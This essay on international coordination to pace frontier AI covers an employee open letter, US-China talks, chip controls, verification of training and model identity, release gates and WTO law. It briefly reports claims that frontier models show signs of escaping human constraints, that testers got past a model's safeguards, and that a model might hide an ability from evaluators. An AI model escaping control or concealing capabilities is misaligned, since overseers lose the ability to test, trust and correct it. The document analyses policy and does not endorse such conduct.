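On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which is reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that automated AI research may bring. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

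Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. OpenAI had already called in June for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because a company that slows down alone risks defeat, but a stag hunt carries the same risk. The two games differ in whether a company would still race if it knew that all the others had slowed down, and the statement suggests that many senior people wouldn't want to.

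Signing a statement requires little of the signer, though. By one estimate, the signatories made up only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also disagreed about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the companies designed the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

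### What Washington and Beijing want

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who now works at OpenAI, signed the statement and argued that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first. Both governments say they want AI to stay under human control, but they disagree about regulation. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

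The US and Chinese governments had made some progress in September, when Xi visited Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned talks on AI for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

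After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi wanted at least minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he wouldn't allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

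There is also some evidence that China shares an interest in safety. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but officials who held this view would have their own reason to want limits on frontier models, whatever the United States offered in return.

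The evidence against a shared interest is mostly about chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy and was trying to build its own.

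In mid-November, the United States also agreed with eight partners to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The accord is meant to keep technology from a rival and doesn't set safety tests. The United States did not join the Paris Call, the other international agreement that month.

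Chip restrictions are better evidence of what the US government wants than a promise of undefined guardrails, because the restrictions reduce American companies' sales and the promise requires no sacrifice. The restrictions suggest that the government wants to lead as well as to avoid falling behind. The shared interest seems real but limited to preventing accidents that neither side wants, such as a model starting a military crisis. The incident channel is a sensible place to start because neither side has to slow down to use it.

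### Secret thresholds and lost access

Even close allies can't easily adopt the American requirements, because the US government uses classified tests to decide which models it reviews. If Japanese officials hear that a model fell below the American threshold, they don't know whether it was tested on its ability to hack a bank and failed, or was never tested on that at all. They can't copy the threshold into Japanese law or check whether the Americans applied it fairly.

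The United States could show the tests to officials from countries it already shares intelligence with, such as the United Kingdom and Australia. For everyone else, it could publish an easier test that gives similar results and keep the hardest tests secret.

Sharing becomes harder still when a safety review also decides which countries get the technology. The June order barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), a European Commission spokesman replied that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the ban a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support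 their own companies, such as Mistral.

Only the Commission's response was official, and it was much milder than the others. But if Europe does build its own frontier models to avoid another shutdown, more developers will be competing, and more will have to agree on any common requirement.

The order may also have discouraged allies from sharing their findings. Three days before the order, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute announced that the institute's team had got past Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours. It isn't clear whether this influenced the order, and the Wall Street Journal reported that a warning from Amazon had alarmed officials. If British officials believe their testers' report led to British hospitals losing a useful model, they may want to keep the next report private. A promise to consult allies before cutting off their access would make it safer for them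 to share bad news.

### What outsiders can verify

An agreement between rivals needs a way to catch cheating. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. A model's weights fit on a few storage drives, so inspectors have to look for other signs.

| | What outsiders can check without seeing secrets | What they can't yet check |
|---|---|---|
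| Training | The most computing a known data centre could have done | What the chips computed, and whether there are hidden data centres |
| Testing | What the model does in an agreed test | Whether the model is hiding an ability |
| Deployment | Whether the public service refuses agreed test requests | How the developer's staff or the armed forces use the model |

Chips are the most promising thing to count. A data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform a million billion operations a second needs about 116 days to do 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors know that it opened 60 days ago, they can tell without seeing any code that it can't have completed a training run of that size on its own. But a developer could spread the training over several data centres, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' requests.

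Inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one on sale. A developer could give them a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the model's weights and changes if anyone alters them. An inspector inside the data centre could later recalculate it to check that the model is the same, without copying the weights, but somebody would still have to let the inspector in. Anthropic and OpenAI now give some outside assessors access to internal information, but neither company is likely to give Chinese inspectors the same access, and the US government might not allow it.

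Military use is the hardest to check. An outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed an AI system's advice before an attack or simply pressed "approve", so the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement depends almost entirely on trust.

Even a rule that inspectors can check may fail to achieve its purpose. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts how the Soviet Union then developed a missile that would enter orbit but strike before completing it, which the treaty didn't forbid. In 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that covered such missiles. A limit on the computing used to train a model has a similar gap, since a developer could train a smaller model and use the saved computing to let it work longer on each task. An AI agreement would need regular revision, because twelve years would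 be far too long to wait to close such a gap.

### What a gate achieves when rivals have none

In late 2026, the best open-weight models came from China and were some months behind the best closed ones. A country can delay the release of its own developers' models but can't stop its residents from downloading the Chinese ones.

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 January, and a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one on 1 July. Under a 90-day gate, defenders get the American model in January and everyone else gets it in April. From July, attackers can use the Chinese model without any safeguards, whatever the American developer does. Extending the gate to December would give defenders no extra time before the Chinese model came out, and would make ordinary customers wait eight months longer.

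After the Chinese release, requiring the American model to pass safety tests before its own release does little to prevent misuse, but it can still prevent accidents. If the American model sometimes deletes hospital records by mistake, proper testing protects the hospitals that would have bought it, even if developers abroad never test theirs.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the least careful developer may determine how well others are protected from misuse. If each of ten developers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe and publishing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries. Most of these projects can't afford to train a frontier model, so an agreement could begin with the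 few countries whose developers can.

### What trade law allows

A country that refuses untested foreign models may face a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The dispute over genetically modified crops suggests how such a case might go. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the European Union had stopped approving new modified crops. A WTO panel ruled on the complaint in September 2006, in *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

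The case fell mainly under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which requires governments to have scientific evidence for their restrictions and normally to base them on a risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, a government may restrict a product provisionally while it looks for more.

The panel found that the EU had in effect suspended all approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay". It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. Six member states had also banned crops that the EU had already approved. They couldn't justify the bans as provisional, because the EU's scientific committees had found enough evidence to assess the risks.

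But the EU lost largely because it kept applicants waiting for a decision. The panel didn't rule on whether the crops were safe, and it didn't object to requiring approval before sale.

These rules don't cover a hosted AI model, because it is a service and can't carry a plant disease or contaminate food. The WTO's agreement on services doesn't require scientific evidence for a safety rule. Where a government has promised to open a market, it has to apply its rules reasonably and decide on applications within a reasonable time. It can also invoke exceptions for public order, health and national security. No WTO ruling has settled how WTO rules apply to frontier models.

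A different agreement covers physical products that contain AI, such as cars. Safety rules for these products must not restrict trade more than necessary, and WTO members presume that a rule based on an international standard meets this condition. A common AI standard would therefore give governments some legal protection, as well as saving developers work.

WTO enforcement is also weak. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, and since then a government that loses a case has been able to block the ruling by appealing, so trade law is a minor obstacle to common AI requirements. A release gate with a deadline and written reasons would avoid the mistakes the EU made with genetically modified crops.

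### Science, trust and interests

Disagreements about test results are the easiest obstacle to overcome, because better science would remove them. In the testing network's joint exercise, AI graders disagreed with human graders in up to 41% of cases. Governments can work together on better graders without giving up a market or revealing a secret. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international work on model evaluations and incident monitoring, but lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and the distribution of chips.

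Verification is the next obstacle because it needs both science and trust. Researchers could develop better ways to tell what a data centre is computing, but governments would still have to admit inspectors. The July statement, whose signatories include some of the people best placed to know, says that the world lacks both the technical and the governance tools for verification.

More trust would solve the problems between allies. The United States already shares military secrets with some of them, and it lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days, so there is little sign of a lasting conflict of interest. But trust may take years to build. Drug regulators on good terms still needed ten years to agree on a common application.

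Common requirements for open weights are harder to reach because publishing weights wins a developer users and influence, and trust doesn't change that incentive. Even the United States, which worries about Chinese models, exempts open weights from its own review. Developers' interests probably wouldn't change until they saw a published model cause serious harm or faced liability for such harm.

The rivalry between the United States and China is harder still to end. The incident channel and the Qiushi essay leave open the possibility that both countries are in a stag hunt, in which case trust would be enough. But the chip restrictions and Bessent's remarks suggest that Washington also values the lead itself, so the rivalry probably won't end unless interests change. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the payoff from releasing alone would have to fall from 5 to below 4. A serious accident might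 lower it by convincing leaders that a lead in a technology they can't control is worth less than they thought.

Content rules are probably the hardest to change because they depend on how a government wants to rule its people. However, countries can leave these rules out of an agreement on dangerous AI abilities.
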